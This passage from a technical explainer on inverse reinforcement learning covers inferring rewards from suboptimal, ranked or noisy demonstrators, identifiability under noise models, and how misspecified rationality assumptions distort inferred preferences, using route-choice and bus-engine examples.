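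They prove that the estimate approaches the true weights as recordings accumulate, if the dynamics are linear, the features are quadratic, the constraints are linear, the noise has zero mean and the solver finds the global minimum. The proof shows that $U$ approaches the optimal sequence, but the analyst can recover the true weights only if that sequence determines them. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (2015) states this requirement as an identifiability condition, under which different parameters must lead to different sets of optimal solutions. Zero weights still satisfy the optimality conditions, so the analyst must again fix the scale of the weights.

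Rickenbach and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulation, repeating each experiment ten times. The table gives the average error in the estimated parameters at two noise levels, relative to the mean control:

| System | Least squares, 5% noise | Corrected, 5% noise | Least squares, 20% noise | Corrected, 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring and damper | 2.38 | 0.57 | 2.89 | 1.05 |
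| Bicycle | 3.20 | 0.29 | 3.18 | 0.98 |
| Blood glucose | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The correction helped in every case, including the bicycle and glucose models, whose nonlinear dynamics the theorems do not cover. The solver needed very careful tuning for the glucose model. For the bicycle model, the error of least squares barely depends on the noise level, so something besides noise probably contributes to it.

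The correction works for mistakes that average out around one optimal sequence. If a pilot always pulls the stick too far, the average will also be wrong. Averaging does not help with the driver's trips either, because there is no route halfway between A and C.

### Limiting how much a demonstrator loses

Minimising the violation uses no information about how good the demonstrator is. An analyst who has such information can use it as a limit. Suppose two drivers share the same tastes. One knows the town well and always takes A, which is optimal. The other takes C, and the analyst knows that C costs at most some amount more than the best route. Since $6w-2$ must not exceed this limit, the results are:

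| Limit on the extra cost of C | Weight on miles | Best route with A closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No solution | None |
| 1 | 1/2 | B |
| 2 | 1/2 to 2/3 | B, tied with C at 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 to 5/6 | B or C |
| 4 or more | 1/2 to 1 | B or C |

With a limit of 2, the second driver's mistake rules out two thirds of the interval that the first driver's trips leave open. Those trips show only that C is no better than A, but the limit on the second driver's mistake means that C cannot be much worse.

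Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, analyse this combination of one optimal demonstrator and several suboptimal ones. They start from the exact feasible set, in which $r=V-\gamma\mathbb{E}[V']-g$ and the loss $g$ is zero on the optimal demonstrator's actions. If demonstrator $i$ follows policy $\pi_i$ and has a value at most $\xi_i$ below the optimum in every state, the losses must also satisfy

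$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t g(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]\ \le\ \xi_i\qquad\text{for every } s.$$

The left side is the demonstrator's total loss from $s$ onwards. The constraint restricts $g$ only on actions that the suboptimal demonstrator takes and the optimal one does not, so a second demonstrator who copies the first adds no information. The most informative demonstrators behave very differently from the optimal one but have a small total loss.

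These constraints limit how large the losses can be but not how small, so they still allow rewards that are almost trivial. In the route example, requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1 excludes such rewards.

### Several imperfect demonstrators and no perfect one

Kim and colleagues drop the optimal demonstrator. Demonstrator $k$ has occupancy measure $d_k$ and a declared limit $\varepsilon_k$. Write $r\cdot d$ for the sum of $r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$ over all state-action pairs. The suboptimality gap of $d$ under $r$, and the set of rewards that satisfy every limit, are

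$$\text{SubOpt}(r,d)=\max_{d'}\,r\cdot d'-r\cdot d,\qquad \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})=\{r:\ \text{SubOpt}(r,d_k)\le\varepsilon_k\ \text{for every } k\}.$$

The entries of $r$ must again be non-negative and sum to 1, since otherwise shrinking the reward would satisfy any positive limit. A reward belongs to the set exactly when some function $v$ satisfies the linear constraints for a perfect demonstrator, with the equation relaxed to an inequality for each demonstrator $k$:

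$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)v(s)-r\cdot d_k\ \le\ \varepsilon_k.$$

The same $v$ serves all the demonstrators, because the best achievable total depends only on the reward.

The analyst can also limit the average excess cost of the driver's trips without deciding which trips were mistakes. If the ten noisy trips cost on average at most 0.2 more than the best route, the weight on miles is between about 0.49 and 0.67.

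Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can shrink but not grow. It shrinks exactly when the new limit $\varepsilon'$ is smaller than the new demonstrator's largest gap across the rewards still in the set. With the driver who takes A, the largest gap of C is 4, so a limit of 4 has no effect in the table.

A stricter but easier-to-check condition is $\varepsilon'<\alpha/|Z|$, where $|Z|$ is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and $\alpha$ is the discounted share of time that the new one spends elsewhere. This is sufficient because all the earlier demonstrators are optimal under a reward of $1/|Z|$ for each pair in $Z$ and zero for all others, but the new one falls short by $\alpha/|Z|$, so the new limit excludes this reward. If earlier demonstrators visited 10 pairs and the new one spends 20 percent of the time elsewhere, the condition requires a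 limit below 0.02.

### Two recovery bounds

Let $d^*$ be the occupancy measure of the truly optimal policy, which the analyst never sees. Kim and colleagues measure the error of the set by how suboptimal this policy can look under any remaining reward:

$$\text{Gap}=\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})}\text{SubOpt}(r,d^*).$$

Their first bound applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. If the mixture has occupancy $d$ and average limit $\varepsilon$, then

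$$\text{Gap}\ \le\ \min_{(d,\varepsilon)}\big\{\|d-d^*\|_1+\varepsilon\big\},$$

where the minimum is over all mixtures. The distance $\|d-d^*\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures.

For the second bound, no demonstrator has to be nearly optimal. Consider any reward $\tilde r$ under which the optimal policy has a gap above $\delta$. Suppose there are a demonstrator $k$ and a reward $r'$, under which $d^*$ is optimal, such that

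$$(\tilde r-r')\cdot(d^*-d_k)>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon_k-\delta\ \le\ \text{SubOpt}(r',d_k)\ \le\ \varepsilon_k.$$

In words, demonstrator $k$ nearly reaches its limit under $r'$, and changing the reward to $\tilde r$ increases the optimal policy's lead over it. If every such $\tilde r$ has a demonstrator like this, the Gap is at most $\delta$. The proof splits the demonstrator's gap into three parts:

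$$\text{SubOpt}(\tilde r,d_k)=\text{SubOpt}(\tilde r,d^*)+(\tilde r-r')\cdot(d^*-d_k)+\text{SubOpt}(r',d_k).$$

The first part exceeds $\delta$, the second is positive and the third is at least $\varepsilon_k-\delta$, so the total exceeds $\varepsilon_k$ and the limit excludes $\tilde r$.

In the route example, an analyst can learn which routes are best from trips on a worse one. Suppose the analyst sees only trips by C and knows that C costs at most 1 more than the best route. The extra cost of C is the larger of $6w-2$ and $4-6w$, so $w$ must be exactly 1/2. Under these weights A and B tie for best, although nobody took either. If the limit were 2 instead, $w$ could be anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3, and the analyst could not tell whether A is better than B.

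Both bounds assume the limits are correct, and neither excludes trivial rewards, under which every policy's gap is zero. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward in the set that most favours the demonstrators' average behaviour over a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse.

### Why a likelihood can keep a constant error

Kim and colleagues also prove that the error of a maximum-entropy likelihood can stay constant while their first bound goes to zero. Their example has one state and two actions, one better than the other. A good demonstrator takes the better action 99 percent of the time, and the limit on its gap is 0.01. Some bad demonstrators always take the worse action, and the limit on their gap is 1, which excludes nothing because no gap can exceed 1.

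The good demonstrator's limit allows the worse action's reward to exceed the better action's by at most about 0.01. The likelihood, by contrast, fits all the demonstrators' choices together. With two bad demonstrators and a temperature of 1 for everyone, 67 percent of the pooled choices are the worse action, so its estimated reward is 0.71 higher than the better action's. Making the good demonstrator more reliable does not remove this error.

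The proposition still holds with different temperatures if the analyst fixes them in advance from the declared limits, because enough bad demonstrators can still outweigh the good one. It does not cover models that estimate each demonstrator's reliability from the data. The bad demonstrators violate the noise model because they consistently prefer the worse action.

### Experiments on a grid and a language model

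Kim and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with 20 portals, each of which carries the agent from its entrance to an exit elsewhere. In one experiment, demonstrator $k$ knew the first $k$ portals, so the last was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal. The table gives the optimal policy's average gap under the inferred reward, over 20 random maps:

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
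|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Declared limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Declared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The results for demonstrators who know one portal each are more surprising, because none of them is close to optimal. Each demonstrator supplies the correct action at one portal, and the method combines these actions. The likelihood is instead highest for what most demonstrators do, and all but one of them ignore any given portal.

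Another experiment applied the idea to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of the five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The trained model then scored pairs of answers, one correct and one with a single wrong tool name. With declared limits, it scored the correct answer higher 63.7 percent of the time after training on one demonstrator and 75.2 percent after training on all five. With maximum entropy, the average was 32.3 percent, worse than guessing.

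This comparison does not isolate the effect of the limits, because the proposed method also received a baseline answer in which every tool was "unknown", and its objective favoured the demonstrators over that answer. The maximum-entropy objective used only the demonstrations, in which "unknown" was common. The demonstrators were also artificial, with a clean division between what they knew and what they did not.

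### When the declared limit is wrong

If a limit is too strict, it may exclude the true reward without warning. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0), so C costs 4 more than A, but the analyst declares a limit of 2. The weight on miles then appears to lie between 1/2 and 2/3. If A closes, the analyst predicts B, or a tie between B and C, but the driver would take C. A limit of 0.5 is further from the truth but less misleading, because no weights satisfy it and the analyst can see that something is wrong. A limit that is too loose keeps the true reward but may rule out few others.

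The limit is often hard to know because it is defined in terms of a reward that the analyst has not yet found. A racing team may know how many seconds a trainee loses per lap, but this bounds the suboptimality gap only if lap time is what the drivers care about. The limit also depends on the scale of the reward, so an analyst who rescales the reward must rescale the limit too.

If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on validation data. Without this check, the analyst might tighten the limit on C until any tighter limit would leave the set empty. That happens at 1, where the weights are (1/2, 1/2), the same weights that minimising the total violation gives.

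### Learning from ranked demonstrations

It may be easier to say which of two demonstrations is better than to say how far each falls short of the best. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX that learns a reward from such rankings. If $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\tau$, the method assumes that

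$$P(\tau_j\text{ ranks above }\tau_i)=\frac{e^{r(\tau_j)}}{e^{r(\tau_i)}+e^{r(\tau_j)}}$$

and chooses the reward that makes the given rankings most probable. This is a probability model of the rankings, but it assumes nothing about how the demonstrators choose their actions or how often they make mistakes.

An analyst can use a ranking of trips to find a better route than any in the data. Suppose the analyst has one trip by B and one by C, and learns that the driver prefers C. Then 6 is less than $2+6w$, so $w$ is above 2/3. A is the best route for all such weights, although neither trip used it. If the trips were by C and D, a preference for C would not narrow the range of $w$, because C has fewer miles and turns than D and is better under any permitted weight.

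Brown and colleagues report that T-REX outperformed its demonstrators on Atari games. It tolerated modest errors in the rankings and could learn from rankings generated automatically by observing a learner improve at a task.

A strict ranking also rules out constant rewards, under which no demonstration is better than another. Kim and colleagues show how to add such a ranking to their constraints when the analyst knows the size of the differences. If one demonstrator beats a second by at least 0.1, and the second beats a third by at least 0.2, then the best and worst policies differ by at least 0.3 under every reward that satisfies the constraints.

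However, rankings can mislead if important comparisons are missing. Kim and colleagues give an example with three actions, the first of which is best. One demonstrator always takes the first action, two almost always take the second, and another always takes the third. The rankings only place each of the first three demonstrators above the last. Two of these three comparisons favour the second action, and because the rewards must sum to 1, the likelihood assigns all the reward to it. Suppose the two who prefer the second action take the first action 1 percent of the time. Adding the two comparisons that rank the first demonstrator above them then moves all the reward to the first action.

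Demonstrators cannot always be ranked. For example, several drivers may be equally good overall but each know a different shortcut. Each driver could still have a declared limit.

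## What a noise model leaves undetermined and gets wrong

A noise model needs neither declared limits nor rankings, because it uses how rarely the demonstrator makes a mistake to infer how much reward that mistake loses. This removes most of the ambiguity that exact optimality leaves if the model is right, but a wrong model may lead the analyst to mistake the demonstrator's errors for preferences.

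### Measuring rewards by the frequency of mistakes

Start with the favourable case, in which the demonstrator follows the causal entropy model exactly and the analyst knows the whole policy. Write $\beta$ for the temperature. The model takes each action with probability $\pi(a|s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}$, where $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')|s,a]$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

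$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\,|\,s,a].$$

Cao and colleagues prove that $V$ can be any function of the state, and that each choice of $V$ gives exactly one reward. To see why, compute $r$ from the formula with an arbitrary $V$. The action values are then $\beta\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)$, and the smoothed maximum of these is

$$\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}=V(s)+\beta\log\sum_a\pi(a|s)=V(s),$$

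so $V$ satisfies the soft Bellman equation. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this equation has only one solution, so $V$ is the value function and $\pi$ is the policy that the reward produces.

The formula resembles the one for an optimal demonstrator, with $-\beta\log\pi(a|s)$ in place of the loss $g(s,a)$. For an optimal demonstrator, the analyst knows only that the loss of an untaken action is not negative. Under the noise model, the analyst can calculate the difference in value between any two actions in a state as $\beta\log(\pi(a|s)/\pi(b|s))$. If a driver at a junction goes straight 90 percent of the time, left 9 percent and right 1 percent, and the temperature $\beta$ is 1, the value of turning left is $\log 10\approx2.3$ lower than that of going straight, and the value of turning right is $\log 90\approx4.5$ lower.

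In the example with 10 states and 4 actions, the policy supplies three independent frequencies in each state, or 30 in total. Each one gives an equation for the reward instead of an inequality:

| Demonstrator | What the policy supplies | Dimension of the set of fitting rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | 30 inequalities | 40 |
| Noise model, temperature known | 30 equations | 10 |
| Noise model, temperature unknown | 30 equations, one extra unknown | 11 |

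The 10 remaining dimensions are the 10 values of $V$, which amount to potential shaping. The eleventh is the scale, because multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. A trivial reward now fits only a demonstrator who takes all actions equally often.

None of this ambiguity matters if the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and changes that leave the expected reward of each action the same. All the rewards in the 11-dimensional set therefore rank policies identically.

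An analyst who allows any reward cannot use the data to test the noise model, because the formula produces a reward that fits any policy giving each action some probability. A restricted reward allows a test because it can fail to fit. Suppose the driver takes routes A, B, C and D in the ratio 64 : 1 : 4 : 1. Comparing B, C and D with A gives three equations for the two weights. The equations for B and D imply weights of $(\ln2,0)$, which correctly predict the frequency of C. If C had been more common, no weights would have satisfied all three equations, and the analyst would have known that the features or the model were wrong.

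Cao and colleagues showed the ambiguity on a random problem with 10 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They gave a search program the demonstrator's exact policy and ran it from six random starting points. The rewards it found reproduced the policy almost perfectly, with errors of around one part in ten thousand in the case they plotted, but did not match the true reward. The program already had the exact policy, so more data could not have helped.

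### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists often remove the remaining ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. Kang calls this an anchor action and credits the classical result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). If the analyst knows $r(s,a_0)$, the formula gives one equation per state:

$$V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')|s,a_0]=r(s,a_0)-\beta\log\pi(a_0|s).$$

There are as many equations as unknown values, and they have exactly one solution because $\gamma$ is below 1. These values then determine the rewards of all other actions. Analysts rarely know the anchor's reward, so they set it to zero.

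A simplified version of Rust's bus engines illustrates the consequences. An engine is either good or worn. If the manager keeps it, it is worn next month, and if the manager replaces it, it is good next month. The temperature is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Three rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour:

| Reward | Keep, good | Keep, worn | Replace, good | Replace, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
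| True | 0 | −2 | −5 | −5 |
| Replacing set to 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping set to 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.2 | −1.2 |

Under all three, the manager replaces about 3 percent of good engines and 20 percent of worn ones each month. Their predictions for worn engines in changed circumstances are:

| Reward | Replacement costs 1 less | Last month before the bus is scrapped |
|---|---|---|
| True | 37% | 5% |
| Replacing set to 0 | 37% | 5% |
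| Keeping set to 0 | 37% | 23% |

The price cut adds 1 to the reward for replacing in every row, so the three rewards still differ only by shaping and predict the same behaviour. This holds for any known addition to the reward as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. Scrapping the bus removes the next month, so the shaping terms no longer cancel. An analyst who had set the reward for keeping to zero would predict more replacements just before the bus is scrapped, when replacement is least useful.

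Setting the reward for replacing to zero does no harm here, because replacing a good engine costs the same as replacing a worn one, and the normalisation only adds 5 to every reward. Setting the reward for keeping to zero implies that a worn engine costs no more to run than a good one, which is false. The choice of zero is therefore an assumption about how one action's reward varies between states, even though it looks like a convention. Behaviour in the original environment cannot confirm or refute that assumption, so the analyst needs other evidence, such as an invoice for the replacement.

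Another restriction is to let the reward depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that this assumption is testable, because many policies are incompatible with it. The bus manager's policy is incompatible because keeping the engine leads to a worn one and replacing it leads to a good one, whatever its present condition. A state-only reward therefore predicts the same replacement rate for good and worn engines, but the observed rates are 3 and 20 percent.

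### Observing the same reward in two environments

The analyst can avoid choosing a normalisation by observing how the demonstrator behaves when the future changes. Suppose the same reward produces policy $\pi_1$ in one environment and $\pi_2$ in another, where the transitions or the discount factor differ. Each policy has its own formula for the reward. Setting the two formulas equal gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_1(a|s)}{\pi_2(a|s)}=\gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[V_1(s')|s,a]-V_1(s)-\gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[V_2(s')|s,a]+V_2(s).$$

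With 10 states and 4 actions, this is 40 linear equations for 20 unknown values. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour in a process that doesn't end, so one dimension always stays free. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the rest of the reward can be recovered if and only if the matrix of the system has rank $2n-1$ for $n$ states, which is 19 here. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the failures in terms of shaping. The reward is not identifiable if shaping it with one potential in the first environment would change it in the same way as shaping it with another potential in the second.

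The bus example meets the requirement if the analyst also has records from the last month before scrapping. The manager has no future to consider in that month, so the choices reveal the difference in immediate reward between keeping and replacing the engine, which is 3 for a worn engine. The reward function that sets keeping to zero implies a difference of 1.2, so these records rule it out.

A commuter does not meet the requirement if every route from home leads to work and every route from work leads home. A bonus for each arrival at work would never affect the choice of route, whatever the discount factor, because the commuter arrives equally often by any route. The analyst therefore cannot tell from the trips whether the commuter likes being at work, which would matter for predicting the commuter's behaviour if the employer began to allow working from home.

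The two environments must also differ enough. Suppose the second set of records for the bus manager comes from a period with a discount factor of 0.8 instead of the last month before scrapping. To find how much more a good engine is worth than a worn one, the analyst divides by the difference between the two discount factors, which is now only 0.1. An error of 0.1 in the log odds of replacing a worn engine therefore becomes an error of 1 in this value. With the last month's records, the difference is 0.9 and the error is only 0.11. Cao and colleagues more generally advise analysts to check that the linear system is well conditioned. In their experiment, adding a second policy with a discount factor of 0.25 was enough to recover the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller than before.

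They also prove that one environment can be enough if the task has a known end. A demonstrator whose reward stays the same behaves differently as the end approaches, and these changes can substitute for a second environment. When each action has only one possible outcome, this works if every state can be reached from every other and the process does not run in a fixed cycle like the commuter's. The analyst must also know any final reward and observe enough of the process before it ends.

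Similar results hold for continuous controls. Cao and colleagues show that, for a system with one state variable and a reward quadratic in the state and the control, a noisy controller's policy leaves three of the reward's six coefficients undetermined. Also observing the policy under a second discount factor determines every coefficient except the constant. Kalman's problem had less ambiguity because its cost had no linear terms and no product of state and control.

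Varying the environment also helps with exactly optimal demonstrators. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers a learner who chooses the environments in which the demonstrator acts. If the choice is unrestricted, the learner needs only a small number of environments to determine the reward except for its scale and an added constant, which no further observation could reveal.

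### Errands and mistakes look the same

Even an analyst who knows the reward cannot tell from a noise model whether unusual choices were good for the person who made them. The hidden reasons in Rust's model and the randomness in the causal entropy model lead to the same choice probabilities, so Kang calls the two models "statistically indistinguishable" from records of states and actions.

The two explanations have different implications for the driver's welfare. At a temperature of 1 with weights $(\ln2,0)$, the driver takes C on four trips in 70. If these trips are mistakes, each one wastes four miles. If the driver has hidden reasons for them, the expected total value of an option, given that the driver chose it, is $Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s)$ by Kang's formulas, which equals $V(s)$ for every action. Trips by C are then exactly as good on average as trips by A, because the driver takes C only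 when an errand makes up for the distance. A navigation system that prevented trips by C would save the driver four miles each time if they are mistakes, but would make the driver miss errands if there are hidden reasons. It is impossible to tell from the trip records which explanation is right, though asking the driver might help.

### When the demonstrator's rationality is unknown

So far the analyst has assumed that the demonstrator prefers better actions to worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what the analyst can infer from behaviour without this assumption. They call the rule that turns a reward into a policy the "planner", and it includes all the demonstrator's biases. The analyst observes the policy and must infer both the planner and the reward.

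The policy alone places no restriction on the reward, because for any reward there is some planner that turns it into the observed policy. The following accounts all predict trips in the ratio 64 : 1 : 4 : 1:

| The driver | Weights | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | (0.69, 0) | Favours low costs |
| Noisily anti-rational | (−0.69, 0) | Favours high costs |
| Indifferent | (0, 0) | Uses the ratio 64 : 1 : 4 : 1 whatever the costs |

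The anti-rational driver loves long distances but tends to do the opposite of what he wants, so he usually takes the shortest route. In the noise model's formula, this reverses the signs of both the reward and the temperature, which leaves all the probabilities the same. Observing the driver in more towns does not help, because the two minus signs cancel in every town.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account that fits, as scientists often do with theories, does not select the intended one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no account that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The indifferent account almost reaches this limit, because it needs only the policy and a reward of zero. So does the account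 that combines the indicator reward for the observed actions with a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The anti-rational account is about as long as the rational one, since it adds only two minus signs.

They also argue that a reasonable account of a real person is much longer than the shortest accounts, because it must record the person's biases in detail. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description of the policy includes the prices people offered, but not which part of a price was bias. Judgements about that vary between cultures, and one person's judgement may change with how the question is presented.

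This last step is weaker than the others, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture with qualitative support. The whole argument also depends on a "reasonable" programming language, since in an artificial language any chosen account can be the shortest. But the problem of the reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, because it arises in any language where negation adds little length. An analyst who acted on the reversed reward would do the worst possible thing for the driver. If the analyst instead looks for a cautious policy without inferring the reward, whichever policy they choose will, under some reward, have a shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one.

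### What can settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone, and that an algorithm needs such assumptions built in. They call these normative assumptions.

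Ruling out the anti-rational driver requires only the mild assumption that people usually do more of what is good for them by their own standards, which a positive temperature expresses. It is harder to agree on assumptions that separate a bias from a taste. One approach is to specify the biases in advance, which helps if the person's errors are among them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann describe, inferred people's preferences together with particular planning errors, such as looking only a few steps ahead.

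Another approach is to learn the planner from tasks where the reward is known. For example, an experimenter could pay drivers for each mile they avoid and observe which mistakes they still make. The analyst must then assume that the drivers plan the same way when nobody is paying them. Armstrong and Mindermann also call a 2019 proposal "a promising first try". It adapts a noisily rational planner with many adjustable parameters to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent.

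Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can help as well. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice, playing poker against Bob, calls his bet with a very strong hand. She may want to win money and think her cards are probably better. Or she may want Bob to win so that he will like her, and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above a half or when it is below. We would still have to establish that the variable labelled as the chance of winning represents it, which is much harder for a brain.

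Rankings of demonstrations also distinguish the rational driver from the anti-rational one. If the driver says the trip by A was better than the trip by C, the reversed weights are wrong. This also assumes that people's statements about their preferences are more reliable than their choices, or at least fail in different ways.

### Which errors in the model are harmless

Most analysts choose a noise model and hope it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022) define "close enough" exactly for an analyst with unlimited data. The demonstrator's true rule $g$ produces the policy $g(R)$ from the true reward $R$. The analyst assumes a different rule $f$ and finds a reward $R'$ for which $f(R')=g(R)$. Assuming $f$ is harmless if $R'$ always leads to the same conclusions as $R$, for example by ranking all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that $f$ can produce the observed policy,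 and that assuming $f$ leads to correct conclusions when the demonstrator does follow $f$.

They then prove that $f$ tolerates $g$ exactly when $g(R)=f(t(R))$ for some transformation $t$ that changes the reward but preserves the conclusions. This lemma reduces the question about human behaviour to one about which reward changes are harmless.

If the analyst needs the ranking of all policies, the inferred reward may differ from the true one only by shaping, scaling and changes that keep each action's expected reward. Of these, only scaling affects behaviour in a Boltzmann model, and it has the same effect as changing the temperature. A Boltzmann model with the wrong temperature therefore still gives the right ranking, but any other error in the model can make the ranking wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches the corresponding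 conclusion for the causal entropy model, where the only harmless error is a wrong weight on the entropy term.

An analyst who needs only the optimal policies can tolerate more error in the noise model, because it doesn't matter how much worse the non-optimal actions are. A Boltzmann model gives the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes the best action in each state more often than any other, even if the frequencies of the other actions follow no pattern. The causal entropy model has no such simple rule, because it gives higher probability to actions that lead to many later options, so its most likely action is not always the best one.

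Under this definition, the assumption of exact optimality tolerates no error. A transformation that preserves the optimal policies also preserves an optimal demonstrator's behaviour, so the analyst could not reach the right answer from any other behaviour. A noise model that is wrong in detail can therefore still improve on the optimality assumption.

In the bus manager example, a wrong discount factor leads to wrong cost estimates and predictions. An analyst who assumed that the manager never looks beyond the present month would attribute the whole choice to immediate costs. From a replacement rate of 20 percent for worn engines, the analyst would infer that replacing costs 1.37 more than keeping, when the true difference is 3. The analyst would also predict a 20 percent replacement rate for the last month before scrapping, when the correct rate is 5 percent.

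These definitions classify an error as harmless or not, but don't measure how much damage it does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, work out how far the behaviour can depart from the model before the reward error exceeds a given threshold. They conclude that very mild departures can cause very large errors.

One reason is that the formula takes the logarithm of a probability, which is sensitive to small changes when the probability is small. Suppose a driver takes a dangerous shortcut once in a million trips, but faulty records make it look like once in a thousand. The recorded policy differs from the true one by less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet at a temperature of 1 the estimated loss from the shortcut falls from 13.8 to 6.9. The error doesn't matter while the shortcut offers nothing, since the driver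 avoids it in either case. But if a delivery company offered a bonus worth 10 for using it, the inferred reward would wrongly predict that the driver usually accepts.

### A false belief that looks like a taste

Recording errors are often small and random, but a person's mistaken belief can affect every decision in the same way. Suppose the driver still has weights $(\ln2,0)$, and so cares only about distance, but has an old map that shows B as 2 miles long instead of 8. The driver then considers A and B equally good, and takes A, B, C and D in the ratio 64 : 64 : 4 : 1.

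The analyst uses the true distances. The trips average 5.05 miles and 5.05 turns, and the maximum entropy model that matches these averages has a weight of about 1.12 on both miles and turns. The analyst concludes that the driver dislikes a turn as much as a mile. This is the only way the model can account for how often the driver takes an 8-mile route with 2 turns when a 2-mile route with 8 turns is available.

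While the driver keeps the old map, the inferred weights predict the main choices well. Now suppose A closes and the driver buys an accurate map:

| Route | Actual driver | Prediction from the inferred weights |
|---|---|---|
| B | 17% | 90% |
| C | 67% | 10% |
| D | 17% | 0.1% |

A navigation system that used the inferred weights would send the driver along B, which is two miles longer than C, to avoid turns that the driver does not mind.

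More data would bring the estimates closer to (1.12, 1.12), the best approximation within the model, but not to the correct weights. Because of the fast rate that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved, the analyst becomes confident in the wrong weights sooner.

With enough trips, the analyst could notice that the model fits badly. For 1,000 trips, the fitted model predicts about 51 by C and fewer than one by D, but the driver makes about 30 and 8. The mismatch appears because two weights cannot fit all the frequencies. If the analyst responded by giving each route its own reward, the model would fit perfectly even though the false belief remained.

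More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann describe how any inference that assumes random noise goes wrong when a person repeats the same suboptimal action. A noise model treats each repetition as an independent choice. If a single misunderstanding causes them all, a hundred repetitions contain little more information about the person's preferences than one.

### Similar routes and unequal drivers

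The analyst can also make the mistake by listing the demonstrator's options incorrectly. Suppose route D has three versions that differ only in which of three parallel side streets they use. The driver thinks of them as one route, and again takes A, B, C and D in the ratio 64 : 1 : 4 : 1. If the analyst's map lists the versions separately, the path model predicts three times as many trips on D as on a single route with the same cost. Fitting the observed trips then requires making D less attractive. The fitted weights change from (0.69, 0) to about (0.84, 0.18), so the driver now seems to dislike turns.

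In this example, the apparent dislike of turns comes entirely from how the map divides up the roads. Routes on real road networks can have many slight variations, and the analyst has to decide which of these the driver would regard as different routes. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan on the effects of specifying the set of choices wrongly.

Differences in skill cause another kind of error. Suppose two drivers dislike distance equally, but one chooses carefully, with a temperature of 1, and the other carelessly, with a temperature of 2. An analyst who assumes a temperature of 1 for both will infer weights of (0.69, 0) for the careful driver and (0.35, 0) for the careless one. Each set of weights ranks its driver's routes correctly, as the result on wrong temperatures implies. But if the council used the weights to decide whose street should get a bypass, it would value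 each mile saved for the careless driver half as much as one saved for the careful driver.
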